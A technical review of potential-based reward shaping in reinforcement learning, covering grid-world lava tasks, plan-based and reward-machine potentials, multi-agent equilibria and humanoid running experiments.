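The agent moves forward or turns on the spot. It sees only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory of earlier steps. It learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards after it were higher than the critic predicted. Each run lasted 3 million steps with γ = 0.99.

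### What an expert must know for each potential

The two potentials are

Φ_line(s) = −d/D and Φ_path(s) = −b/B,

where d is the straight-line distance to the goal, b is the number of moves on the shortest route around walls and lava, and D and B are the values of d and b at the start. Both potentials therefore rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Neither counts the turns that the agent has to make.

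An expert needs only the coordinates of the agent and the goal to write Φ_line, but Φ_path also requires the complete map. A program has to run breadth-first search (BFS) on each new map, spreading out from the goal one cell at a time and recording each cell's distance in moves. Only training uses the map, and the finished policy works from the agent's limited view.

Suppose lava fills column 4 except for an opening in row 2. The agent starts in column 1, row 1, and the goal is in column 7, row 7. D is about 8.5. B is 12 on every map, since the agent can pass through any single opening without a detour. Now suppose the agent is in column 3, row 6, right beside the lava. It is only 4.1 cells from the goal in a straight line, but 13 moves away by the shortest route, because it has to go back up to the opening. Φ_line is −0.49 there, which suggests that the agent is halfway to the goal. Φ_path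 is −1.08, slightly worse than at the start. The shaping rewards for the agent's next action are:

| Action | Φ_line | Φ_path |
|---|---|---|
| Move one cell towards the opening | −0.04 | +0.09 |
| Turn on the spot | +0.005 | +0.011 |
| Step into the lava | +0.49 | +1.08 |

With Φ_line, the agent loses reward for the only move that leads to the goal.

### Results on the lava task

The main measure was the area under the success curve. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested each agent on 20 unfamiliar maps every 20,000 steps and plotted its success rate over the course of training. An area of 1 would mean that the agent succeeded on every map from the beginning, so the measure combines the speed of learning with the level the agent reached. These are the averages for LavaCrossing with the 7 × 7 view:

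| Shaping | Area | Final success rate | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 |
| Straight line | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 |

They compared groups of ten runs with a permutation test, which divides the 20 results into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. They corrected the p-values for nine comparisons. The shortest-path potential was better than the straight-line potential by 0.39 (p = 0.014) and better than no shaping by 0.27 (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not differ reliably from no shaping (p = 1.0).

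A p-value of 0.0499 is barely below the usual limit of 0.05 and would be weak evidence on its own. But the result was clearer with the 5 × 5 view, where the areas were 0.79 with the shortest-path potential, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.44 without shaping. The shortest-path potential's advantage of 0.35 over no shaping had a p-value of 0.007. Runs with the shortest-path potential also varied less. With the 7 × 7 view, their standard deviation was 0.09, compared with 0.32 without shaping.

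How the unshaped agents failed helps explain the difference. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of their episodes ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps, they had mostly learned to avoid it, and most failures were time-outs. In 88% of these time-outs, the agent never crossed the lava line, so the main problem was finding the opening. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening. Agents trained with it timed out on the near side in 6% of episodes, compared with 23% for the straight-line potential, and revisited places in a third as many of their steps.

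The shortest-path agents had an additional advantage because their rewards contained information from a map they couldn't see. The straight-line potential also uses hidden coordinates, but it contains no information about obstacles. The experiment can't show whether supplying this information another way, such as giving the path length directly to the critic, would work as well. This uncertainty doesn't change the practical result for an expert who has a map.

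### Why the agent earns a reward for dying

The table for the cell beside the lava contains a surprising entry: stepping into the lava earns by far the largest shaping reward. This follows from the rule that the potential must be 0 at terminal states. Lava ends the episode, so its potential is 0, and the shaping reward for stepping into it is

F = γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s).

Both potentials are negative everywhere except at the goal, so −Φ(s) is positive. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a reward of 0.5 for a step into lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shortest-path potential has the same problem, and its reward for dying is largest in the cells with the longest route to the goal.

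*Reward Machines* (2020) describes an earlier example, in which an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. The potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode, so the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1. Delivering the coffee gives a shaping reward of 1 plus a base reward of 1, so it is still the best way to end the episode.

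Policy invariance holds for the same reason. Over an episode that ends in a terminal state, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 1 in both MiniGrid tasks. An agent gets this total whether it dies after five steps or reaches the goal after 16. Their returns differ only in the base reward, which is 0 for dying and about 0.96 for reaching the goal. An optimal agent therefore never chooses lava when it can reach the goal.

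Early in training, the critic's estimates don't yet reflect these totals. If the agent in the example stands still beside the lava with Φ_line, it receives a reward of 0.0049 per step. With a discount of 0.99 per step, these rewards add up to 0.49 if the agent stands there forever, exactly what it would get for dying. But PPO adds up its critic's prediction errors over time with weights that shrink by a further factor of 0.95 per step. While the critic's estimates are still close to zero, PPO therefore credits standing still with only about 0.08, and stepping into the lava with the full 0.49. Dying looks better until the critic has learned that states with a low potential have more shaping reward still to come.

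Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| Shaping | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Shortest path | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight line | 0.533 | 0.582 |

The straight-line potential probably caused the most deaths because it draws agents to the edge of the lava and penalizes them for walking back to the opening, so they spend more time where a wrong step is fatal. The size of the reward for dying can't explain the higher number of deaths, since the shortest-path potential gives a larger reward in cells like the one in the example.

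Early deaths did not prevent learning. With the 5 × 5 view, the shortest-path agents died more than twice as often as the unshaped ones but still learned much faster. A simulated agent can restart after dying, but for a physical robot, faster learning might not justify the extra failures. Policy invariance does not prevent these failures because it does not constrain behavior during training.

An expert might try to solve the problem by lowering the potential near the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by subtracting 0.118, the value of one cell of straight-line progress, from Φ_line in every cell next to lava. It made no measurable difference to learning (0.47 compared with 0.45), and the early death rate was 0.563. The change doesn't deter the agent because, under the formula, it loses 0.118 (slightly discounted) when it enters a cell next to lava but gets the full amount back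 if it then steps into the lava. On most maps the opening also lies between lava cells, so the agent loses reward on the correct route as well.

Giving the lava a negative potential would remove the reward for dying, but it would break the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which requires the same potential at all terminal states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up this guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed. When only the goal earns a base reward and all terminal potentials are 0, every finite episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero potentials at terminal states.

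### The same distances without the potential form

As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded some agents for increases in the straight-line potential without penalizing decreases. None of the 20 runs learned either task, and in the final tests the agents went in circles in almost every episode.

Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around at each end. Each lap earns up to 0.118, and endless laps have a discounted value of about 2.0. Walking straight to the goal in 16 steps is worth roughly 1.7, including the bonus for progress, so circling can be the better policy under this reward. Only 54 such laps fit into an episode, for a total of at most 6.4. The agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5, so they must have found longer circuits that wasted fewer actions on turning. This was the only condition with fewer early deaths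 in lava than no shaping, at a rate of 0.077.

The experiment shows that the penalty for losing potential is essential. When the same distance was used as a potential, an agent earned 2.05 to 2.50 in undiscounted shaping rewards in an episode that timed out, and most agents learned the task.

### A task that needed no help

On SimpleCrossing with the 7 × 7 view, the agents learned well without shaping, which left little room for improvement. Neither potential made a detectable difference. The area under the success curve was 0.89 without shaping, 0.90 with the straight-line potential and 0.88 with the shortest-path potential.

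With the 5 × 5 view, shaping hurt performance. The area fell from 0.94 without shaping to 0.82 with the straight-line potential (p = 0.002). It fell further, to 0.65, with the shortest-path potential, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22) because the runs varied so much. Three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned the task, and the other seven averaged about 0.93, almost the same as without shaping.

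In the three failed runs, almost every training episode lasted until the time limit. The agents were going in loops. A policy without memory can't escape a loop if it always takes its preferred action, because once it returns to the same cell facing the same way, it repeats the same actions. The per-step term seemed a likely cause, because it gives an agent with a negative potential a small reward for every step. A timed-out episode in these runs gave an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

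Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potential by 1 in all non-terminal states, which turns the small reward into a small penalty, and trained ten more agents. Two still never learned. Among the eight that did, timed-out episodes now earned less shaping reward than successful ones, as intended, but the agents looped about as often as before. The average area was 0.61, no improvement on 0.65.

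But the shift also lowers the shaping reward for the final step from 0.08 to −0.92, which cancels all but about 0.04 of the base reward of 0.96. The agent therefore receives most of its reward for progress along the way and almost none for reaching the goal. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents with the shifted potential were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three of ten with the unshifted potential.

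The cause of the failures is unknown. The critic may have trouble because, with shaping, it has to learn the original value minus the potential, and the potential depends on the agent's position on a map that the critic can't see. A smaller view makes this harder. The training software could also be the cause, since it rescales rewards according to how much they vary and so changes the shaping rewards from the size the designer intended. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation. They also used one published set of PPO settings for MiniGrid in every condition, and tuning the settings separately for each reward might have prevented some of the failures.

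They expected shaping to help more when agents saw less of the map. To test this, they counted the steps that successful agents took from the line of obstacles to the goal. They did not detect any effect of view size on how much shaping helped, but the intervals were wide and this part of the route is only 6 to 14 steps long.

### Earlier experiments with distance rewards

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Keeping Your Distance* that rewards based on straight-line distance can trap an agent behind a wall. They trained PPO agents to steer a point through a maze with continuous positions and to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze. A successful episode earned 1, and an unsuccessful one earned minus the distance from the final position to the goal. In five runs per maze, no agent with this reward ever reached the goal. In the point maze, the agents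 kept going to a corridor near the top because leaving it would have increased their final distance.

This reward is not potential-based. Failed episodes always earn more reward the closer they came to the goal, whereas in PBRS the potential of the last state cancels or, if the episode ends at a distant time limit, almost vanishes. This difference may explain why seven of the ten straight-line agents on LavaCrossing eventually learned and none of the agents in the earlier mazes did, but the mazes also differed in size, and the agents moved differently in them.

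Distance can mislead an agent even when there are no walls. Trott and colleagues also gave agents a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all switched off, and rewarded them for how closely the grid matched a target picture. Switching a random pixel usually made the match worse, so the agents quickly learned not to switch any. An expert who checked only whether the distance function had a single best point would have missed this problem.

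Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, requires no map. The agent plays two episodes with the same start and goal, and each unsuccessful episode earns more reward if it ends far from where the other ended. The agent always learns from the episode that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that episode succeeded or the two ended near each other. This makes a dead end less attractive once the agent goes there regularly. With this method, agents found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. In the longest U-shaped mazes, however, it worked well only when the threshold for how near the two episodes had to end was chosen carefully. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not compare it with the shortest-path potential, so it is unclear how much a map would help an expert who could use Sibling Rivalry instead.

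Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested shaping on a wider range of tasks in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They created 77 shaped versions of 33 MiniGrid tasks, including the two crossings. One of their potentials was the negative of the number of moves the agent would need to reach the goal if there were no obstacles, which has the same weakness as straight-line distance. The others counted doors opened and objects picked up.

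They used a measure called the effective horizon to predict how much shaping would change the number of steps an agent needs. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead an agent must plan exhaustively before random play gives a good enough estimate of what follows. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for deep Q-networks. For deep Q-networks, a simpler measure that ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps did better, at 0.70. The analysis included only tasks that the agent solved both with and without shaping, so it can't show how often a misleading potential stops an agent from learning at all, as happened in some of the 2026 runs.

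Khabibullaev and Dandekar classify this shaping as exact PBRS for γ = 1. Laidlaw and colleagues used γ = 1 in their theory and added Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which is correct for that value. But they trained their MiniGrid agents with γ = 0.99, because the agents did much worse with γ = 1. For those agents, the formula lacked the factor γ on Φ(s′), so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

Their crossings were also much easier, because each task had a single fixed map and an agent could learn one sequence of actions. Without shaping, PPO needed a median of about 126,000 steps to find an optimal policy for that version of LavaCrossing. When the map changed every episode, one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's ten unshaped agents with the larger view had not learned the task after 3 million steps.

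Most other evidence for shortest-path distances comes from rewards that don't have the potential-based form. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite drone experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which the success rate at the highest speed was 0% with straight-line distance and about 44% with shortest-path distance. They know of no study but their own that compares the two distances in the exact potential-based form for agents with a limited view, and theirs covers only two small grids.

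## Expert plans, for one agent and for a team

In a task with several subtasks, even a complete map does not give a good potential, because the best direction depends on what the agent has already done. An expert may know the subtasks and a sensible order for them without knowing the exact movements each requires. Plan-based shaping uses this knowledge. The expert describes the task in a few symbolic actions, a planning program finds a sequence of them that reaches the goal, and the potential rises with each completed step. Grzes and Kudenko (2008) introduced the method in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a maze with flags.

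### A plan for collecting six flags

The maze has 13 × 18 cells and consists of five rooms and two halls. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the only reward is proportional to the number of flags it has collected. One of the six flags, D, is in the same room as the goal, and that room opens onto the hall where the agent starts. An agent that picks up flag D and walks to the goal gets a quick reward and may never discover that collecting all six flags would earn more.

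The expert writes two actions in STRIPS, a standard planning notation that lists what must be true before an action and what changes after it. MOVE takes the agent from one area to a connected area. TAKE picks up a flag in the agent's current area. The expert also lists which areas connect and which area holds each flag, but doesn't need to know where in the area the flag is. A standard planner used this information to produce a plan of 16 actions.

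To link the plan to the maze, a program translates the agent's exact state into an abstract one, which consists of the area the agent is in and the flags it holds. Seven areas and 64 combinations of flags give 448 abstract states. The potential is the number of plan steps that lead to the current abstract state:

| Plan step | Area | Flags held | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Hall A | None | 0 |
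| Move to hall B | Hall B | None | 1 |
| Move to room C | Room C | None | 2 |
| Take flag C | Room C | C | 3 |
| Move to room E | Room E | C | 4 |
| Take flag E | Room E | C, E | 5 |
| Take flag F | Room E | C, E, F | 6 |
| Move to room C | Room C | C, E, F | 7 |

Room C has three different potentials, depending on which flags the agent holds. In the 1999 flag task, the potential rose only when the agent picked up a flag. Here it also rises when the agent enters the right room on the way to a flag.

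Most of the 448 abstract states are not in the plan. If they had a potential of 0, an agent that had completed six steps would lose 6 for leaving the planned route, and could get stuck if the next step was impossible. Grzes and Kudenko instead give these states the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has completed six steps then loses only 0.06 for leaving the route, the same as for any other move that completes no step. They also store the highest value for each of these states to keep it from changing constantly. Devlin (2013) points out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this method makes the potential dynamic.

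The agent loses little by leaving the route, but it gets no guidance while it is off it. Flag A comes fifth in the plan. An agent that takes flag A first is in an abstract state that the plan doesn't contain, and it stays off the plan until it has also collected flags B, C, E and F.

### One good route or a value for every state

In ten runs without shaping, agents using SARSA never learned to collect more than one flag. With the plan-based potential, they learned to collect all six in some runs. A potential that only counted flags was not enough, since it drew the agent to the nearest flag. DynaQ, which also learns a model of the maze and practises on simulated steps, collected 5.4 flags on average without shaping and all six in every run with the plan.

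Grzes and Kudenko also applied a method by Marthi to the expert's knowledge. A program treated the 448 abstract states as a small MDP, computed each state's value and used these values as the potential. This potential should be more informative than a single plan because it estimates V* everywhere, so an agent that takes flag A first still gets guidance. But with SARSA it worked worse than counting flags.

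The reason seems to be that the potential rose along many routes at once. In one closely examined run, the agent visited 202 abstract states, compared with 106 for an agent with the plan. It kept trying different long routes and learned none of them well before settling on the short route with flag D. A potential close to V* is therefore not always the most useful for an agent that might settle early on a poor solution. With DynaQ, which spreads reward information faster, the abstract values worked well.

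### Plans with mistakes in them

An expert's plan may contain several kinds of mistakes. Grzes and Kudenko first added a door between rooms E and B that the planner didn't know about. This did no harm, because an agent that found the door went from a potential of 6 to 9 in a single move, earned a reward of about 2.9, and so quickly learned to use the shortcut.

The opposite mistake, a plan that relied on a door that did not exist, was much worse, and SARSA failed. The agent had to detour from room E to room B through room C and hall B, and its potential did not rise anywhere along the way. DynaQ still found a nearly optimal route.

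They also tested two faulty plans, one that left out flag B and one that had the agent collect the flags in an inefficient order. Most agents did no better than the plan they were given. Only DynaQ with the plan-based potential found the missing flag, and only DynaQ with the plan and flag count combined improved on the inefficient order. Policy invariance still held, but the other agents did not benefit from it within 100,000 episodes.

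One remedy is to let the agent correct the plan. Devlin describes a design, developed with Efthymiadis and Kudenko, in which the agent looks for planned steps that never succeed and for facts that the plan leaves out. The agent updates the symbolic description, and the planner produces a new plan and thus a new potential. In tests with incomplete plans, these agents identified the missing flags early in training. Within a few hundred episodes they performed about as well as agents with a correct plan, while agents that kept the original plan remained suboptimal throughout.

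### Long plans and the patience of the agent

Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) argue in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can often overcome a bad plan without revising it, provided the potential has the right shape. Other researchers had found plan-based shaping unreliable when the plan was flawed. Müller and colleagues attribute this to potentials that did not meet the method's requirements, such as having a value of 0 at the end of every episode.

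A potential that rises by the same amount with each plan step causes a further problem. The per-step term penalizes the agent for every move that completes no plan step. Müller and colleagues calculate how many moves n it can make before these penalties use up the reward for the last step:

n = log(Φ_before / Φ_after) / log γ − 1,

where Φ_before and Φ_after are the potentials before and after the step. With γ = 0.99, the agent can make 67 moves after going from step 1 to step 2, but only 8 after step 11 and 3 after step 21. If the next subgoal is farther away than that, the agent may learn to avoid the later steps altogether. With an exponential potential, the ratio is the same for every step, so n is too. For the base of 32 that they used, it is 343.

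They tested both potentials with Q-learning on four grid tasks, each with a different kind of flawed plan:

- **Mario:** The agent needs two keys from a lower level to open a door. The expert doesn't know that one key is hidden in a box, and sends the agent down a ladder that breaks after one use. The agent has to go down through a tube instead and save the ladder for the way back.
- **Household:** A robot has to unlock two doors and recharge itself. The expert can't tell the keys apart, so the plan accepts any key for either door.
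- **Household with extra steps:** The plan begins with ten useless steps that lead to a key that opens nothing.
- **Minecraft:** The agent has to make a series of tools. The plan starts by collecting four pieces of wood, but the agent can carry only one at a time.

They compared these agents with unshaped Q-learning and with ASGRL, an algorithm that splits a task into subtasks and trains a separate policy for each. Each combination had ten runs of 500,000 steps:

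| Task | No shaping | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Did well | Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Household | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than no shaping | Reliable | Reliable and faster |
| Household with extra steps | Same as above | Slightly slower than above | No success | Best |
| Minecraft | No success | No success | One unreliable run | All ten runs |

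In Minecraft, all ten agents with the exponential potential solved the task reliably after 150,000 steps. They skipped the impossible steps at the start of the plan and collected wood again whenever they needed it later. ASGRL failed because it needs at least one achievable order of subgoals.

According to the training description, the agents moved entirely at random until they first reached the goal, and then gradually reduced the share of random moves. It is therefore unclear how the potential could have helped them find the Minecraft goal the first time. All agents also stored their learned values in tables. In a 16-step plan with a base of 32, the reward for the first step is only about 2.5 × 10⁻²³. A table that starts at zero can rank actions by a difference that small, but the difference would probably have no effect on a neural network.

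Another option is to weaken the guarantee. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) defines a larger class of shaping rewards that includes the potential-based ones. These rewards are meant to preserve where the agent ends up in the long run, but not necessarily the best way to get there. In several simulated robot manipulation tasks, agents with approximate plans learned significantly faster with this shaping than with PBRS.

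### Automata, and not knowing which stage the task is in

A plan is a single sequence, whereas an automaton can also represent alternative routes and failures. A reward machine is an automaton whose states are the stages of a task. Certain events move it from one state to another, and each transition has a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the coffee delivery task described earlier, on a 12 × 9 grid. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The agent's position alone doesn't determine whether entering the office earns a reward, so the agent also keeps track of the machine's state.

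A program can derive a potential from such a machine by treating each change of stage as a single step and calculating the value of each stage. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. If these values are used as the potential, the agent loses 0.09 on each step before it fetches the coffee, earns 0 for fetching it, and loses 0.1 on each later step until the delivery. With the negative potentials given earlier for this task, these small losses become small gains.

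This works only if the agent can tell which stage it is in. If a faulty sensor reports coffee when there is none, the agent moves to the next stage and goes to the office without coffee. Parac and colleagues address this with Prob-IRM, in which the agent estimates the probability of each stage from its sensor readings and uses these probabilities to calculate extra rewards. A simple way to do this would be to average the potentials, weighted by probability, so an agent that is 80% sure it has the coffee would have a potential of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

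An averaged potential depends on the agent's whole history, but its terms still cancel along every path. The program has to set it to 0 when the episode actually ends, not when the agent believes it has. This is possible in Parac and colleagues' setting because the agent observes the actual ending.

Prob-IRM also learns the machine, so the expert only has to name the relevant events and provide sensors for them. A logic program searches for a simple machine that fits the agent's past episodes, giving less weight to uncertain ones, and searches again whenever an episode doesn't seem to fit the current machine. At various levels of sensor noise, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten machines, and better than agents that relied on a neural network with memory.

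### Several learners and the choice of equilibrium

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, regardless of which agents receive it and what their potentials are.

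The proof in Devlin's thesis fixes the policies of all agents but one. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent problem, so shaping doesn't change its best response to the others. This holds for every agent, so a set of policies is an equilibrium with shaping exactly when it is one without shaping.

However, most games have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. A fixed potential has the same effect as changing the starting values in the Q-table, which influence what an agent tries first and therefore what the other agents experience and learn. A single agent that keeps exploring can eventually correct a bad start, but in a group, the others may have adapted to its early behavior by then, so that no agent gains by changing alone.

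Devlin demonstrated this with a small coordination game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which always earns 5, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents pick one of two actions. They earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and picking the same action. Picking different actions is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better on the safe route.

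Unshaped agents learned the best solution in less than 10% of 100 runs. This is understandable, because two agents that still act at random earn 0 on average on the risky route and 5 on the safe one. Devlin then tried several potentials:

- A potential that rose towards agreement made the best solution much more common.
- One that rose along the safe route led the agents to the safe solution every time. With γ = 0.99, the first agent earned an extra 4.9 for choosing the safe route and lost 5 for choosing the risky one.
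- One that rose towards disagreement worked better on average than the one that rose towards agreement. It drew the agents onto the risky route more often, where they discovered that agreeing paid more.
- Potentials that changed at random throughout training also led to the best solution more often than no shaping.

As the theorem predicts, the agents did not settle on disagreement in any of these cases. But because the random potentials succeeded, the game is weak evidence that expert knowledge helps. Almost anything that made the first agent try the risky route more often seems to have helped.

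### Joint plans and conflicting plans

Devlin also extended plan-based shaping to teams, using a two-agent version of the flag maze. Once both agents have reached the goal, each receives a reward of 100 for every flag that either has collected. Each agent observes only its own position and the flags it holds.

In one version, a central planner divided the work. The first agent's plan was to collect flags A and B, and the second's was to collect F, E, C and D. In the other version, each agent received a plan made as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags. Whenever one agent took a flag, the other could no longer complete its plan.

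Over 30 runs, agents with either kind of plan did better than unshaped agents. Agents with the joint plan consistently learned to collect all six flags and did significantly better than all the others. With conflicting plans, the first agent usually went straight to the goal and left all the flags to the second. The pair still collected all six, but took longer and so received a smaller discounted reward.

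Devlin tried several ways to reduce the conflict. When each agent was rewarded only for its own flags, the first agent started collecting some, but the pair no longer found all six. Starting every Q-value at 600, the maximum reward, made the agents explore more and brought the results closer to those of the joint plan. But in a maze with 12 flags, this took so long that Devlin completed only one run. Shortening the plans to four flags each, so that only two appeared in both, also helped, but someone has to compare the plans to shorten them this way, which removes much of the advantage of making them separately.

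When Devlin added a third agent to the maze with 12 flags, agents with plans alone did about as well as before, even when the plans conflicted, while unshaped agents and those that used the flag count did significantly worse.

### Keeping and winning the ball

In KeepAway, an exercise from simulated robot soccer, a team of keepers tries to hold on to the ball while a team of takers tries to win it. In Devlin's experiments, three keepers played against two takers with a fixed strategy on a 20 × 20 metre field, and learned where to move when they did not have the ball. To encode the expert knowledge that keepers should spread out, Devlin used the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to its two teammates as the potential, and doubled the resulting shaping reward.

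He ran each setting 30 times, using two ways of describing the field to the agents. With one, the shaped keepers ended up holding the ball significantly longer than the unshaped ones (p = 1 × 10⁻⁸). With the other, they also did better and learned faster, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07).

Devlin then let the takers learn instead, with potentials that encouraged them to spread out, to divide the roles of tackling and marking, or to do both. The results depended on the size of the field and the teams. With two takers on a 40 × 40 metre field, shaping helped at first, but the takers without shaping caught up after two hours of training and were significantly better after eight (p < 0.005). With four takers against five keepers on a 50 × 50 metre field, the takers with the potential for spreading out learned fastest and ended up better than all the others (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵).

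Devlin explains the poor result on the smaller field as convergence to a different joint policy. This fits the theory, but the agents used an approximation instead of a full Q-table, so they may not have reached an equilibrium. Performance also depended on the scale of the potential. For takers with both kinds of advice, the best weight he found for the advice to spread out was 3 on the 40-metre field and 0.25 on the 50-metre field.

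A potential for a team can also come from the team's reward instead of an expert. Difference rewards give each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. In later work with Yliniemi, Tumer and Kudenko, Devlin used the team's reward without the agent as a potential. Agents with this potential did better than unshaped agents and those with many handwritten potentials, but worse than agents that learned directly from difference rewards, which have no comparable guarantee.

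## A humanoid robot learning to run

In most of the grid and flag tasks, the agent chooses among a few actions and receives its reward at the end. A running robot controls many joints at once, and engineers usually reward it at every step. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested whether potential-based shaping has the same benefits for such a robot. Shaping hardly sped up learning, but it made the weights of the shaping terms much easier to choose.

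### The robot and its rewards

The robot was a simulated MIT Humanoid with fixed arms and ten leg joints. A hundred times per second, a neural network received 38 numbers, including the joint angles, the body's tilt and velocity, and the commanded velocity, and output a target angle for each joint. The network learned with PPO, the algorithm from the lava experiments. In each run, 4096 copies of the robot trained in parallel for about 98 million steps in total, which took around 30 minutes on a desktop computer.

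The main part of the base reward was 10 × exp(−e²/0.5) per step, where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. A similar term with a weight of 5 rewarded turning at the commanded rate, so perfect tracking earned 15 per step. The base reward also included small penalties for jerky movements, high torques and joints near their limits, and a penalty of 100 if the robot tipped over or its limbs collided.

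Jeon and colleagues then wrote three shaping terms that are common in work on humanoids:

| Term | Highest when | Maximum | Weight as direct reward | Weight as potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | The torso is upright | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Height | The body is 0.6 m above the ground | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Joints | The legs match and do not twist inward or outward | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary, or direct, shaping, the robot receives the value of each term at every step, up to 11 in total. To turn a term into a potential, Jeon and colleagues used the same function as Φ and rewarded only changes in its value. They tuned the base reward first and kept it fixed, then tuned the shaping weights until the robot ran reasonably well. They compared the groups by base reward alone.

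### Leaving out the discount factor

Learning was unstable with the standard formula, so Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, while PPO still discounted by 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. Omitting γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to exact PBRS at each step, the same term as in the open grid. This extra term is a direct shaping reward with a hundredth of the weight. With the weights in the table, it is at most 0.06 per step, far less than the 15 for tracking. However, Jeon and colleagues don't specify whether their software also multiplies rewards by the time step of 0.01 seconds. If it scaled the direct terms this way but not the changes in potential, the extra term would be as large as a direct term with a weight of 1.

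### Similar speed, different gaits

Jeon and colleagues trained ten robots with each of the three rewards, and all three groups reached similar performance. The robots trained with potentials learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher base reward, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. With ten runs per group, a twofold difference in variance could easily be chance, since a standard F-test would require a ratio of about 4 for significance.

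The gaits differed more than the scores. Robots without shaping turned their legs inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suspect that robots adopt this posture early in training because it improves sideways balance and prevents falls, and then never unlearn it. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. The robots with potentials also earned more base reward, so the inward gait was probably a poor solution that shaping helped them avoid, although the leftover direct reward may have contributed.

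Direct shaping influenced the final posture more than potential-based shaping did. Robots trained with direct shaping ran at an average body height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.6 m the engineers had specified. Robots trained with the same function as a potential averaged 0.639 m. Robots with direct shaping followed the commanded velocity most closely, but the average difference between the two shaped groups was not significant. The robots with potentials had the higher total base reward.

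Halfway through training, the direct shaping rewards were close to their maximum, while the potential-based ones were spread around zero. Jeon and colleagues see this as support for policy invariance, but the support is weak. In any steady gait the robot returns to the same posture after each stride, so the changes in potential cancel whether or not the gait is optimal.

To test sensitivity, Jeon and colleagues trained robots with the base reward and one shaping term at a time, varying the term's weight from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. With direct shaping, high weights led the robots to give up base reward to satisfy the term. The orientation term reduced base reward the most, since a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. With potentials, base reward changed far less across the range of weights. The researchers show this in learning curves and don't give a single number for the difference.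 A term with no effect would also produce flat results, and the unshaped robots scored nearly as well. The corrected gait suggests that the potentials together had an effect, but the sweep measured only base reward, so it can't show whether each potential still improved the gait at the lowest weights.

### What a weight changes

The weight on a direct term sets how much base reward the robot should give up for that term. Suppose a leaning gait earns a base reward of 14 per step and scores 0.8 for orientation, while a stiff, upright gait earns 12 and scores 1. With a direct weight of 5, the leaning gait is better, by 18 to 17. With a weight of 50, the stiff gait is better, by 62 to 54, so an engineer who raises the weight from 5 to 50 changes the task, perhaps without meaning to.

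With an exact potential, the shaping rewards of both gaits add up to −wΦ(x₀), where w is the weight and x₀ the starting state. The leaning gait therefore still earns more total reward, whatever the weight. The joint term is highest when both legs have the same forward angle, but in running one leg swings forward while the other swings back. Adding this term directly to the reward therefore penalizes the robot whenever its legs are apart. If the term is used as a potential instead, the robot loses reward as its legs separate and regains it within the same stride as they pass each other.

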